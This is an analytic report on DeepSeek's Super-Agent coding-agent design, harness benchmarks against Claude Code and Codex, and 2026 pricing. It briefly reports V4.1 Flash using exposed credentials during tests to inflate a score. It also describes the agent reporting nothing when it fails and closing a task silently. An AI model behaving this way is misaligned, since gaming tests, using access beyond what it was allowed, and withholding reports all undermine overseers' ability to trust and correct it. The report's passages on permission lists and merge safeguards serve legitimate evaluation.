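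DeepSeek splits the work between a router, a session that stays running and talks to people, and a set of workers, each with its own session and a single task. The workers report to the router, and only the router replies to the user. The design is a compromise between using one session and using many. Running every task in one session would keep all the information together, but the tasks would have to wait for each other and their details would get mixed up. Separate sessions are faster, but they can produce conflicting results and all message the user.

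DeepSeek recommends the strongest available model for the workers, because they write the code. The router can use a lighter, faster model, since it mostly reads messages and assigns them.

字母榜's *详解Super Agent* responds to a recent Anthropic article, which argued that a group of subagents is less efficient than a single agent. 字母榜 says that a main agent has to split one job into closely connected parts and keep coordinating them, while DeepSeek's router hands out whole jobs. This is a fair answer as long as the jobs are independent. If two workers change the same code, DeepSeek relies on both receiving the same notifications, so they can notice the conflict but may not resolve it.

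### How events reach a worker

An ordinary coding agent starts work when a person types a request, while Super-Agent starts in response to an event, which DeepSeek calls a trigger. The trigger could be a chat message, an email, a calendar reminder, a comment on someone's code or the result of an automated test.

Most of these events need no action, and having a model read them all would be slow and expensive. Ordinary code therefore filters them first by simple criteria, such as which group a message came from and whether a person or a bot sent it. A model then reads what remains and compares it with rules the team wrote in plain language.

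Related events, such as all the comments on one proposed change, form a thread. When the router gives a worker a task, the worker subscribes to the task's thread and receives later comments directly. The router can still see them but doesn't have to pass them on.

The router can't fit the full history of every task in its input, so it works with short summaries and ID numbers. If someone mentions an old task, the router can look up the message, use its number to find the thread, and use the thread's number to find the worker that handled it.

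Batching helps keep the single router from becoming a bottleneck. Events that arrive while the model is busy are handled together in its next request, and most of the input is the same whether there is one new event or several. 李 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构* that batching cut the model's time per decision from 6.4 seconds to 1.6 in DeepSeek's tests. For example, a request that took 12.8 seconds and settled eight events would average 1.6 seconds per decision.

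### One bug report from chat to fix

Suppose a developer writes in the team's group chat, without mentioning the agent, that exporting an empty order produces a blank file. The team has a written rule, like one in DeepSeek's article, that the agent should reproduce reported bugs quietly and fix them if the fix is simple.

1. The code filter lets the message through, because it comes from a person in an approved group.
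2. The model judges that the message describes a real fault and that the team's rule covers it.
3. The router opens a task and starts a worker, which subscribes to the chat thread.
4. The worker exports an empty order and gets the same blank file, so it has reproduced the fault. It then looks for the cause, changes the code and runs the tests.
5. The worker opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the project. The router posts a link in the original chat.
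6. A reviewer comments on GitHub that the program should display a message instead of creating a file. The comment goes directly to the worker, which revises the change.
7. A person checks the result and merges it into the project.

If the worker can't reproduce the fault at step 4, or if the fix is complicated, the agent reports nothing, so the developers never learn that it tried. This avoids distracting them but could also hide useful information.

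DeepSeek says an internal version already works this way every day, including on DeepSeek Harness's own code. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Drops Enhanced Coding Agent With Aim To Rival Anthropic* (2026) similarly describes an agent that can watch developers' chats and suggest solutions without being asked. With its default settings, however, the public prototype would stop after step 2 of the example, recording that it would have accepted the task but taking no action.

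### Where a person must approve

A team lists the users who may give the agent work by mentioning it. The team can also open a chat group or GitHub project to let anyone there do the same. Pogorelec (2026), in *DeepSeek open-sources Super-Agent, a coding agent that watches team chats for work*, reports that the program running the agent enforces these lists, so nobody can extend the agent's permissions by writing new ones into a comment.

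DeepSeek advises teams to check the records of which messages not addressed to the agent the agent would have accepted before they switch on automatic mode. This is a sensible way to find out whether the filter mistakes jokes and complaints for bug reports.

By default, the agent doesn't turn on automatic merging under its own account, so a person has to merge each change. A team can change this by naming another account for merging in its written instructions for delivering work. The prototype's own code contains no merging rules, so this safeguard depends more on the model following instructions than the lists of allowed users do.

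### What the prototype leaves out

DeepSeek released the code under the MIT licence as a research prototype that was "not an official DeepSeek product", a phrase Constantin quotes. Rhea read the source code and found most of the machinery for distributing work, but several of the more ambitious ideas were missing.

| Part of the design | DeepSeek's article | Public prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of work | Chats, email, calendars, code reviews, test results | One GitHub repository and, optionally, Feishu |
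| Messages that don't address the agent | It acts if a team rule covers them | It only records them by default |
| Router and workers | Separate layers | Included |
| Router's tools | Possibly no access to a command line | Has access to a command line |
| Model, task records and working computer | Kept apart, so that one can fail without losing the others | Not included |
| Watchdog | Checks whether a task is making progress and restarts it if needed | Model-based version not included |

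Feishu is the workplace chat app of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The missing watchdog matters most for long unattended jobs, because an ordinary monitor can detect that a program has crashed but not that a worker has spent two hours on the wrong file.

### Test results

DeepSeek tested the design with artificial tasks in a simplified environment. Half of the tasks finished within 12.4 minutes and 95% within 15.7 minutes, which 李 describes as clearly better than one session with subagents. When DeepSeek removed the direct subscriptions, the router made about 30% more decisions, and input read from the cache rose from 23.2 million to 31.8 million tokens.

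These results support the claim that the design is fast and that subscriptions save work. They measure time and tokens, not whether the fixes are correct. The design uses more tokens overall than a single session, so the user pays more to save time. 李 treats the figures as preliminary.

Rhea's small test, published on 1 December, is a useful independent check. Rhea set up a simple restaurant ordering program with six modules, planted bugs in it, and reported five of them on GitHub within six seconds. The bugs included a rounding error in the bill and stock levels that could fall below zero. Rhea mentioned the agent in every report, but after three minutes it had not started any workers or shown an error.

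The cause was a flaw in how the prototype checks GitHub. It looks for new notifications every 60 seconds and accepts only reports created after the previous check began, but GitHub's notification appears about 20 seconds after the report. Suppose the prototype checks at 12:01:00 and 12:02:00, and someone files a report at 12:00:50. The notification arrives at 12:01:10, after the first check. The second check finds the notification but skips the report because it was created before 12:01:00.

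The problem affects any report filed in the last 20 seconds before a check, or about a third of reports filed at random times. Other users had found the same flaw on the day of the release and again on 3 November. One of them wrote a fix that looks back an extra five minutes and discards duplicates. As of Rhea's article, nobody from DeepSeek had replied to either discussion.

Rhea then added a comment to each report, timed to avoid the gap. All five workers ran at once, and the last to finish declared its change ready 3 minutes and 38 seconds after the last comment. All five changes passed tests that the workers had not seen, and none broke the program's existing tests. The model use cost 3.99 yuan, well under one US dollar.

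The bugs were easy, each confined to one file, so the result is better evidence about running jobs in parallel than about difficult programming. It is also not entirely clear which model did the work. Rhea chose V4 Pro for the workers and found that the router was running V4.1 Flash. If DeepSeek was still routing V4 Pro requests to Flash, the workers may have used Flash too.

The agent was less reliable at communicating. It accepted changed instructions mid-task, kept a change Rhea had added by hand, and once stopped within 35 seconds of being told to. But when Rhea sent another stop request after the work was finished, the agent closed the task without replying and left the pull request open. It also didn't ask a question when Rhea gave it a vague request, although DeepSeek's documentation tells it to ask one specific question at a time. An agent meant to save attention should send few messages,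 but it should still tell people when it has stopped.

### Unattended work in Claude Code and Codex

Developers could already give other agents work to do without supervising them. Claude Code could run tasks on Anthropic's computers, including on a schedule, and people could start it from Slack or by mentioning Claude on GitHub. In May 2025, OpenAI had launched a cloud version of Codex that handled several tasks in parallel, each in its own sandbox, and proposed pull requests. A few months later, OpenAI let teams assign tasks to Codex from Slack.

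With its default settings, the Super-Agent prototype offered users little that was new, since it also waited for someone to mention it. Like the rest of DeepSeek Harness, it needed a machine that the team itself kept running.

The design's two more distinctive features are a single router that tracks all the team's tasks across chat and GitHub, so people don't have to manage separate sessions, and rules the team can write to let the agent start work without a request. Smith (2026), in *DeepSeek Wants Coding Agents to Stop Waiting for Instructions*, warns that this kind of autonomy creates new problems with permissions, monitoring and checking the code. No direct test compares the prototype with Claude Code or Codex on unattended work.

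字母榜 compares Super-Agent with another Anthropic product, Claude Duet, which was in preview at the time. Duet reads a person's email and calendar, prepares a morning briefing and checks for important news every few hours. It can draft a reply by itself, but needs approval before sending a message, making a payment, signing a document or deleting anything. Both Duet and the prototype act on events without waiting for a new instruction each time, although Duet does office work for one person and the prototype works for a software team.

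### Releases after October

DeepSeek continued to develop the harness in November. It specified version 0.2.1-rc.3 for the prototype. This was a release candidate, a nearly finished version put out for final testing. DeepSeek had not updated the prototype since its original upload when Rhea tested it. Amplifying also lists plans for an official plugin marketplace and a support programme for plugin authors, but DeepSeek had not yet explained how developers could take part.

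## Tests against Claude Code and other harnesses

DeepSeek set out to match Claude Code, but a test of the two products would compare their models as well as their harnesses. If one product scored higher, the cause could be its model, its harness or how well they work together.

Let *S*(model, harness) be the score of a model in a harness, with DSH for DeepSeek Harness and CC for Claude Code. The gap between the two packages is the sum of two simpler gaps:

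*S*(DeepSeek, DSH) − *S*(Claude, CC) = [*S*(DeepSeek, DSH) − *S*(DeepSeek, CC)] + [*S*(DeepSeek, CC) − *S*(Claude, CC)]

The first bracket changes only the harness, and the second changes only the model. Both can be measured because Claude Code can run DeepSeek's models. Independent researchers have measured the second and have also tested DeepSeek's models in several other harnesses. Nobody appears to have measured the first.

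### One DeepSeek model in seven harnesses

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks that resemble ordinary office and software work. Each run started from the same files in an isolated folder and could last up to 150 turns. The harnesses kept their own instructions, tools and ways of shortening the record of a run.

A program scored the finished files, without an AI judge. It divided each task into three to seven parts and added up the weights of the parts that passed:

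*Q* = *g* × (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

Here *x* is 1 for a part that passes all its checks and 0 otherwise, *w* is the part's weight, and *g* is 0 if the agent broke a safety rule and 1 if it didn't. In a task about cleaning sales data, an agent that got everything right except the report, which had a weight of 0.21, scored 0.79. It would have scored zero if it had also tampered with a protected file.

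These are the results for DeepSeek's two models, with scores out of 100. "Full credit" is the share of tasks in which every part passed.

| Harness | V4-Pro, mean score | V4-Pro, full credit | V4-Flash, mean score | V4-Flash, full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 69.5 | 27.0% | 68.3 | 27.7% |
| OpenCode | 69.0 | 29.2% | 66.2 | 26.3% |
| Claude Code | 68.7 | 25.2% | 64.8 | 25.2% |
| Hermes | 67.3 | 28.8% | 67.4 | 29.9% |
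| Goose | 66.0 | 25.9% | 65.9 | 28.5% |
| Nanobot | 64.9 | 25.2% | 60.9 | 23.7% |
| OpenClaw | 64.3 | 27.0% | 66.8 | 28.5% |

V4-Flash scored 7.4 points higher in its best harness than in its worst, and V4-Pro scored 5.2 points higher. Averaged over all seven harnesses, V4-Pro was only 1.3 points ahead of V4-Flash. On these tasks, the choice of harness mattered more than the choice between DeepSeek's larger and smaller models.

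The ranking depends on what counts as success. With V4-Pro, Claude Code came third by mean score but tied for last on full credit, with 69 tasks fully completed to OpenCode's 80. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once. With 274 tasks and a full-credit rate near 27%, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so most of the differences in the full-credit columns could be chance.

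Some models also work better with particular harnesses. Claude Code scored 0.9 points above the average harness across all ten models, and V4-Flash averaged 65.8 across all seven harnesses. If the two effects added up, V4-Flash would have scored 66.7 in Claude Code, but it scored 64.8. In Codex, it scored more than a point higher than the same calculation would give. The worst match for Claude Code was Kimi K3, which scored 60.0 there and 69.5 in OpenCode.

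No harness was best for every model, and Claude Code came first only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Yao and colleagues did not test DeepSeek Harness or any Claude models. Their results are useful to someone who wants to run DeepSeek's models in Claude Code, but they don't show how well Claude Code works with the models Anthropic builds it for.

### How a harness changes the result

The most extreme case in the same study was Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Part of the reason was that Qwen repeatedly tried to use a tool called "read" or "read_file" to open text files. OpenCode has such a tool, but in Goose, models have to use a shell command, and Qwen often failed to switch. Other models in Goose used the shell.

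One of V4-Flash's problems in Nanobot came from how that harness shortens the record. In 38 of the 237 runs the researchers inspected, Nanobot replaced a tool's result with a notice about shortening before the model had seen the result. In one repair task, Nanobot kept plenty of the model's old reasoning but removed the recent evidence the model needed. The model kept rereading small pieces of the source code and didn't start writing its fix until its 46th request.

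V4-Pro's results could also differ between harnesses on a single detail. One task was to review expense claims under a company policy, including a claim with a missing receipt. A correct answer had to cite an exception in the policy. V4-Pro cited it in three of the seven harnesses, while four other models cited it every time.

A harness's tools can matter even more than these details. In *GameASG-Bench*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write 47 complete browser games, and gave V4-Flash different tools in different runs. It solved 18 games with every tool, seven with none, and six when it could only read and write files. Adding a syntax checker to file access raised that to nine. An agent that can run its game and try the controls has a chance to find its own mistakes.

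The limit on turns had a similar effect. V4-Flash solved seven games with a nominal limit of 30 turns, 13 with 60 and 18 with 120. At the lowest limit, only ten of the 47 games reached the evaluation, because Claude Code stopped the other runs before they finished. Anyone comparing two harnesses under different limits could easily mistake this effect for a difference in quality.

### Equal scores on different games

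Zhang and colleagues also compared V4-Flash in Claude Code and Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, on the same tasks at the highest reasoning setting. Each game had to fit in one HTML file and include a small testing interface that let the evaluation software set up a situation, carry out a player's action and read the state of the game. The software also used real mouse and keyboard input in a browser. A game counted as solved only if it passed every check of its source code and every applicable check of its basic and core functions. All 47 tasks were solvable, because the researchers had a working reference game for each.

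V4-Flash solved 18 games in each harness, but they were not the same 18:

| | Solved in Codex CLI | Not solved in Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved in Claude Code** | 10 | 8 |
| **Not solved in Claude Code** | 8 | 21 |

If success in one harness were independent of success in the other, about seven games (18 × 18 ÷ 47) would be expected to work in both. The actual number was ten, only a little higher. Someone who switched harnesses because the totals were equal could find that eight games that used to work no longer did.

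Some of those changes may have nothing to do with the harness, because a model's answers vary from run to run and each combination ran only once. Without a second run in the same harness, we can't tell how many of the 16 games would have changed anyway. The totals are equal, but with 16 of 47 results differing, the margin of error on the difference between the harnesses is about 17 percentage points either way.

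V4-Flash reached the same total in both harnesses, but it wrote an average of 203,600 output tokens per game in Claude Code and 112,800 in Codex CLI. The finished games were also smaller in Codex, averaging 69.5 kilobytes compared with 85.2 in Claude Code. Yao and colleagues also found that V4-Flash used fewer tokens in Codex. Because of cache hits, a lower token count doesn't always mean a lower bill. V4-Pro used a third more tokens in Codex than in Claude Code but cost a third less.

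In one game, Sortie, V4-Flash succeeded in both harnesses. In Codex, it tested with real input and found that clicks landed in the wrong place. In Claude Code, it found through its own tests that items kept their old state after a restart, and then fixed the animation and sound.

V4-Flash failed in Claude Code on a driving game called Turbo Smash Beast. Resetting the game through the testing interface stopped its clock, so the car no longer responded to the controls. The agent had tested the interface by advancing the clock itself, and the driving on a freshly loaded page. Both tests passed, but it never tested the two together. Because of errors like this, V4-Flash solved only 38% of the games in Claude Code, even though it passed 89.3% of the browser checks on average.

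### Patent work and numerical problems

On patent work, Claude Code had a clear lead. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatentAgentBench*, tested seven models in four harnesses on 510 cases, including searches for earlier inventions, translations and drafts of new patents. The only tool they supplied was a patent search service. Each score is an average over eight kinds of task:

| Harness | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | Average of the six models other than Opus 5 |
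|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.5 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| Codex | 18.8 | not tested | 25.4 |
| OpenClaw | 20.0 | 24.4 | 24.6 |
| Hermes | 23.1 | 38.4 | 24.1 |

V4-Pro scored 8.7 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex, although it had done slightly better in Codex on Yao and colleagues' general tasks. Nearly half of the gap came from "claim charting", in which the agent matches each technical feature of an invention to evidence in other documents. V4-Pro scored 40.8 on claim charting in Claude Code, 9.3 in Codex and zero in OpenClaw. It was better at drafting patents in Codex, where 35% of its drafts met the experts' standard, compared with 25% in Claude Code.

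If a run failed to execute, the researchers retried it up to three times and then counted the case as a failure. Some harnesses may therefore have lost points because a run broke down before the model could finish its answer, so a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean the model reasoned badly.

Claude Opus 5 did best in Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, and scored 1.7 points lower in Claude Code. It scored lower in OpenClaw than V4-Pro did in Claude Code, so a weaker model in a good harness beat a stronger model in a poorly matched one, at least on this kind of work. GLM-5.3 was an exception to Claude Code's lead, scoring highest in Codex.

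A smaller study also favoured Claude Code. *NextEval* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave V4-Flash 92 numerical problems, each requiring it to find the lowest value of an unknown function in a limited number of trials. The study ran every problem ten times in both Claude Code and its own harness, with the same instructions and 18 tools. Claude Code scored 0.999 and the other harness 0.947, on a scale where the best system at each level of accuracy gets 1. The repeated runs make this result less subject to chance than most, but the problems differ greatly from everyday programming.

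### DeepSeek Harness against Codex

Only one of these studies included DeepSeek Harness. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessMinusMinus*, tested version 0.2.0-rc.1 while developing a method for making harnesses use fewer tokens. They wanted to compare each harness with a modified version of itself. Their results for the unmodified harnesses nevertheless allow a rough comparison with Codex:

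| Test | Model | Codex | DeepSeek Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 98 tasks | Qwen | 89 solved | 70 solved |
| HumanEval, 98 tasks | MiMo-v2.6-pro | 92 solved | 95 solved |
| MBPP, 257 tasks | Qwen | 236 solved | 232 solved |
| MBPP, 257 tasks | MiMo-v2.6-pro | 248 solved | 251 solved |
| GAIA2, 96 scenarios run three times | DeepSeek Flash | 52.4% | 56.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 tasks | DeepSeek Flash | 14 solved | 10 solved |

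HumanEval and MBPP consist of short programming exercises, and GAIA2 of simulated everyday tasks with apps.

The most striking gap is in the first row, where DeepSeek Harness scored 71% and Codex 91% with what appears to be a version of Alibaba's Qwen. With Xiaomi's MiMo, DeepSeek Harness was three tasks ahead on the same exercises. On MBPP, the two harnesses were within four tasks of each other with either model. A large fault in DeepSeek Harness should have shown up in more than one row, so a poor match with the Qwen model is the more likely explanation.

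Token use varied just as much. On HumanEval with Qwen, DeepSeek Harness used 96,280 tokens per task, compared with 66,720 for Codex. On MBPP with the same model, DeepSeek Harness used less than half as many tokens as Codex.

In the GAIA2 study, Codex connected to the model through OpenAI's Responses API, while DeepSeek Harness used Anthropic's Messages API. DeepSeek Harness also reached MiMo through an interface compatible with Anthropic's. A provider may handle tools or reasoning differently in the two formats. Such a mismatch caused the slow Atlas Cloud run that Fidanov described. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from the connection rather than from the harness's tools or instructions.

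Jiang and colleagues also set unusual conditions. They told every agent to save tokens, and on the two sets of programming exercises they stopped it after 300 seconds. Neither set provides much evidence about long jobs in large projects, where a harness does the most.

Their repeated measurements give some idea of the noise. The unmodified DeepSeek Harness solved 225 of 257 MBPP tasks in one experiment and 232 of the same tasks in another. In the Terminal-Bench row, Codex leads by four tasks, but in another experiment on the same 18 tasks it solved ten, as many as DeepSeek Harness. On GAIA2, two runs of an unchanged Codex had almost the same success rate, but their token use differed by 9%.

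An early GAIA2 run scored only 3.13% because of a bug in the scoring software. The software changed the judge's "True" to "true", which the next program did not recognise. After the researchers fixed this, DeepSeek Harness scored 40.6% and Codex 37.5% on the same 32 practice scenarios.

The modified version of DeepSeek Harness is better evidence of how much the software around a model matters. With the same Qwen model, it solved 84 of the 98 HumanEval tasks instead of 70, and used 11,620 tokens per task instead of 96,280. It improved on 22 tasks and did worse on eight, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.016).

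The main idea is to avoid asking the model for a decision it has already made. The model can write several commands in advance, each with a condition. For example, it may decide to save a program, compile it, and run the tests if compiling succeeds. The harness then checks the conditions and runs the commands without another request to the model. DeepSeek's own Code mode reduces requests in a similar way.

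However, most of the saving seems to have come from other changes. The harness skipped 147 requests by this method, but the total number of requests fell by 539, from 954 to 415. Jiang and colleagues had also shortened the model's input and changed how the agent finishes a task. On MBPP with the same model, the modified version solved only four more tasks than the original, although it again used far fewer tokens.

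DeepSeek Harness did badly on one test outside programming. On VisualWebArena, where agents use screenshots to navigate websites, it completed 5.3% of 546 tasks with a small Qwen model. The baseline, a plain harness, completed 14.8% with the same model.

### DeepSeek's models against Claude in the same harness

For the second bracket, the best evidence on coding comes from the browser games. Zhang and colleagues ran all three of these models in Claude Code, at the highest reasoning setting:

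| Model | Games solved (of 47) | Core checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 18 | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 15 | 83.9% |

Opus 5 was six games ahead of V4-Flash and cost nearly 50 times as much per game. Assuming the two sets of results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 7 percentage points in V4-Flash's favour to 33 in Opus 5's. Opus 5 was probably better, but 47 games are too few to show by how much, and certainly too few to conclude that V4-Flash is better than V4-Pro.

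The harness also affected the gap between models in the patent tests. Opus 5 beat V4-Pro by 9.2 points in Claude Code, 15.3 in Hermes and 4.4 in OpenClaw. In Claude Code, more than half of the gap came from drafting, where 66.7% of Opus 5's drafts met the standard, compared with 25% of V4-Pro's. The two models scored almost the same on translation.

These gaps are much larger than the 0.6 points that separated V4 Pro from Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's test. Both models fixed nearly all the bugs in that benchmark. A complete game or patent application has many more parts, and one faulty part can make the whole thing fail.

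Claude Code may also give Claude an advantage. Anthropic develops the two together, and V4-Flash did worse in Claude Code than its results elsewhere would predict. A comparison inside Claude Code is fair for someone choosing a model to use there, but it may exaggerate the difference between the models themselves.

Neither comparison names V4.1 Flash or includes any of Anthropic's Fable models. In early September, DeepSeek began sending V4-Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, so later results labeled "V4-Pro" may be from V4.1 Flash. V4.1 Flash also reportedly used exposed credentials during tests, inflating one score.

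### The missing comparison

A direct test would run one current DeepSeek model and one current Claude model in both harnesses, on the same tasks. The browser games fill half of the table:

| | Claude Code | DeepSeek Harness |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4-Flash** | 18 of 47 | no result |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 24 of 47 | no result |

Combining other studies is not a reliable way to fill the right-hand column. DeepSeek Harness did slightly better than Codex on GAIA2 with DeepSeek Flash, and Codex matched Claude Code on the games with V4-Flash, which might suggest that DeepSeek Harness is at least as good as Claude Code. But the tasks and software versions differ, so either result might not hold under the other's conditions. With V4-Pro, for example, the order of Codex and Claude Code changed between general work and patents.

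The test would also need roughly 520 tasks to measure the difference between the harnesses to within five percentage points, if about a third of the results differed, as in the browser games. Running each task several times would show how much of the variation is due to chance. DeepSeek Harness would need to run in Standard mode, because the Minimal mode that DeepSeek uses for its own model tests leaves out most of what the company built to compete with Claude Code.

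## Prices, funding and user numbers, August to November 2026

The cost of using each company's models is easier to compare than the quality of the two harnesses, because both companies publish prices per million tokens. DeepSeek changed its prices twice in four weeks, so many articles and comparison sites have old figures. A page for developers on DeepSeek's own website still lists the prices from before the first change.

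### DeepSeek's two price changes

DeepSeek (2026) announced the first change along with the finished version of V4 Pro. It took effect at midnight Beijing time at the start of 17 August. DeepSeek introduced separate peak and off-peak prices and pointed out that the off-peak price was 50% lower. But both were higher than the old price, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*:

| US dollars per million tokens | Old price | New, off-peak | New, peak |
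|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, cached input | 0.0028 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| V4 Flash, other input | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| V4 Flash, output | 0.28 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| V4 Pro, cached input | 0.003625 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| V4 Pro, other input | 0.435 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| V4 Pro, output | 0.87 | 1.98 | 3.96 |

The price of cached input for V4 Pro rose the most, to six times the old price off-peak and twelve times at peak. Most of a coding agent's input is cached, so the change raised costs more for agents than for chatbots.

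The peak hours are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, Monday to Friday. A programmer working office hours in China therefore pays the peak price for most of the day, while one working office hours in New York pays the off-peak price all day.

The second change was a cut on 10 September, when DeepSeek replaced V4 Flash with V4.1 Flash. Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that the new model costs $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for other input and $0.60 for output off-peak, and twice as much at peak. Off-peak input was almost back to its price before August, but output still cost more than twice what it had then.

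DeepSeek (2026) attributed the cut to a more efficient design. The intermediate results stored for cache hits take up an eighth of the disk space and a quarter of the fast memory on the chips that they needed in the previous generation. DeepSeek noted that cache hits often make up a large share of an agent's cost.

In the same announcement, DeepSeek said it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash from 14 September, at Flash prices. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells AI computing, reports that DeepSeek dropped this plan before it took effect. Later test results labelled "V4 Pro" are therefore probably from V4 Pro.

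### Current prices

This table lists the latest prices for both companies' main models, in US dollars per million tokens. The V4 Pro prices date from August. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and, for the newest model, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Cached input | Other input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 0.006 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
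| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | 0.022 | 0.66 | 1.98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak | 0.044 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.10 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.20 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 4 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.20 | 8 | 40 |

Anthropic charges the same for cached input on its three largest models, although their other prices differ by a factor of four. Using a stronger Claude model for a long job therefore raises the cost by less than the headline prices imply.

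### The cost of one coding session

If *h* is the share of input that comes from the cache, then

input cost = tokens × [(1 − *h*) × full price + *h* × cached price]

Suppose a session uses 10 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. An agent would use that much input in about 96 steps if it started with 10,000 tokens and added 2,000 at each step. By the end, the record would be 200,000 tokens long. The provider would charge full price for each of those tokens once, which covers 2% of the input, and the other 98% would be cache hits.

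That happens to match the 98% that the 钛媒体 reviewers saw when they ran V4 Pro in Claude Code. With Opus 5.5, the input would cost

10 × (0.02 × $4 + 0.98 × $0.20) = $2.76

and the output another $2. These are the results for four models, with 98% of the input cached, as in Claude Code, and with the 99% that the reviewers saw in DeepSeek Harness:

| Model | Output | Input, 98% cached | Input, 99% cached | Total, 98% cached | Total, 99% cached |
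|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.060 | $0.059 | $0.045 | $0.119 | $0.105 |
| V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.198 | $0.348 | $0.284 | $0.546 | $0.482 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.00 | $2.76 | $2.38 | $4.76 | $4.38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4.00 | $3.56 | $2.78 | $7.56 | $6.78 |

The choice of model affects the total cost far more than raising the cache rate from 98% to 99%, which lowers it by 8% to 12%. Opus 5.5 costs about 40 times as much as V4.1 Flash off-peak and 20 times as much at peak.

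Two informal runs on different tasks can't show that DeepSeek Harness has this advantage. The runs may also have differed in length, and longer sessions have a higher share of cache hits. In the example, an agent that worked for 196 steps instead of 96 would reach 99% in the same harness.

The table leaves out Anthropic's charge for storing text in the cache. Storing text for five minutes costs 25% more than ordinary input, which would add about $0.20 to the Opus 5.5 session. Each cache hit renews the five minutes, but a developer who takes a longer break has to pay for the whole record again. If the record is 200,000 tokens long, the next request would cost about $1 for input instead of 4 cents. DeepSeek's price list has no separate storage charge.

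In the same example, with 98% of the input cached, the session would have cost 21 cents with V4 Pro before DeepSeek's August price rise. Afterwards it cost 55 cents off-peak and $1.09 at peak, so the actual cost for an agent rose to between 2.6 and 5.2 times what it had been.

These figures assume that every model uses the same number of tokens and finishes the job, but token use and success rates varied widely in the tests. V4.1 Flash saves about $4.64 per session compared with Opus 5.5. If a programmer costs $60 an hour, less than five minutes of correcting mistakes would cancel that saving. The price difference matters much more to a company that runs thousands of sessions a day with little supervision.

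### Subscriptions

Many individuals pay for Claude Code through a subscription rather than by the token. Anthropic's older guide *Choosing a Claude plan* lists Pro at $20 a month or $200 a year. Max costs $100 a month and has five times Pro's usage limits (Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*). Anthropic has since added Ultra, with ten times Pro's weekly limit.

All three plans include Claude Code, but access to the models differs. Pro subscribers have to buy extra credits to use Fable, while Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half their weekly limit on it. Anthropic also offers Max subscribers $100 a month in API credits, which equals the plan's price and would pay for 21 of the Opus 5.5 sessions above.

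DeepSeek Harness is free and has no subscription, so its users pay only for the model. The price of one month of Pro would buy about 168 of the example sessions with V4.1 Flash off-peak, or four with Opus 5.5 through the API. Pro may well allow more than four such sessions, but Anthropic doesn't state its limits in tokens, and the limits depend on the model, the length of the conversation and the size of the files.

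### Price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic

American companies cut prices while DeepSeek prepared to raise its own. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) attributes the lower prices to customers trying to control rising AI bills, some of whom had moved to Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's.

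OpenAI made an existing model cheaper, while Anthropic added a new model, Opus 5, priced below its most expensive one. Opus 5 came out before DeepSeek released its harness, so the harness can't have been the reason for Opus 5's price. Cheap Chinese models had already been putting pressure on prices, and OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing with each other.

Anthropic later cut its prices. Opus 5 cost $5 for input, $25 for output and $0.50 for cached input, according to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*. With Opus 5.5, the first two prices fell by 20% and the third by 60%. The example session would have cost $8.40 with Opus 5 and costs 43% less with Opus 5.5. Anthropic's prospectus put the saving per task at about 40%, which the lower prices alone could account for. Fable 5.2 is also 20% cheaper than Fable 5.1 for input and output.

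### DeepSeek's fundraising

DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. In May, The Information reported that Liang Wenfeng planned to be the largest investor in the company's first funding round, of up to 50 billion yuan. The Chinese battery maker CATL also planned to invest. DeepSeek closed the round in mid-June, raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of more than $50 billion.

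The Information linked the decision to Anthropic, reporting in a headline on 26 June that Mythos, the powerful model Anthropic had released to selected organisations in April, had "spooked" DeepSeek. By July, DeepSeek was trying to raise another 50 billion yuan and considering a stock-market listing in Shanghai in 2027. It was still working on the second round in late August.

These reports rely on unnamed people who know DeepSeek's finances, and their revenue figures are not directly comparable. In July, The Information put annualised revenue at more than $400 million and close to $500 million. In August, it reported actual revenue of about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) for the first seven months of the year, roughly ten times the total for 2025.

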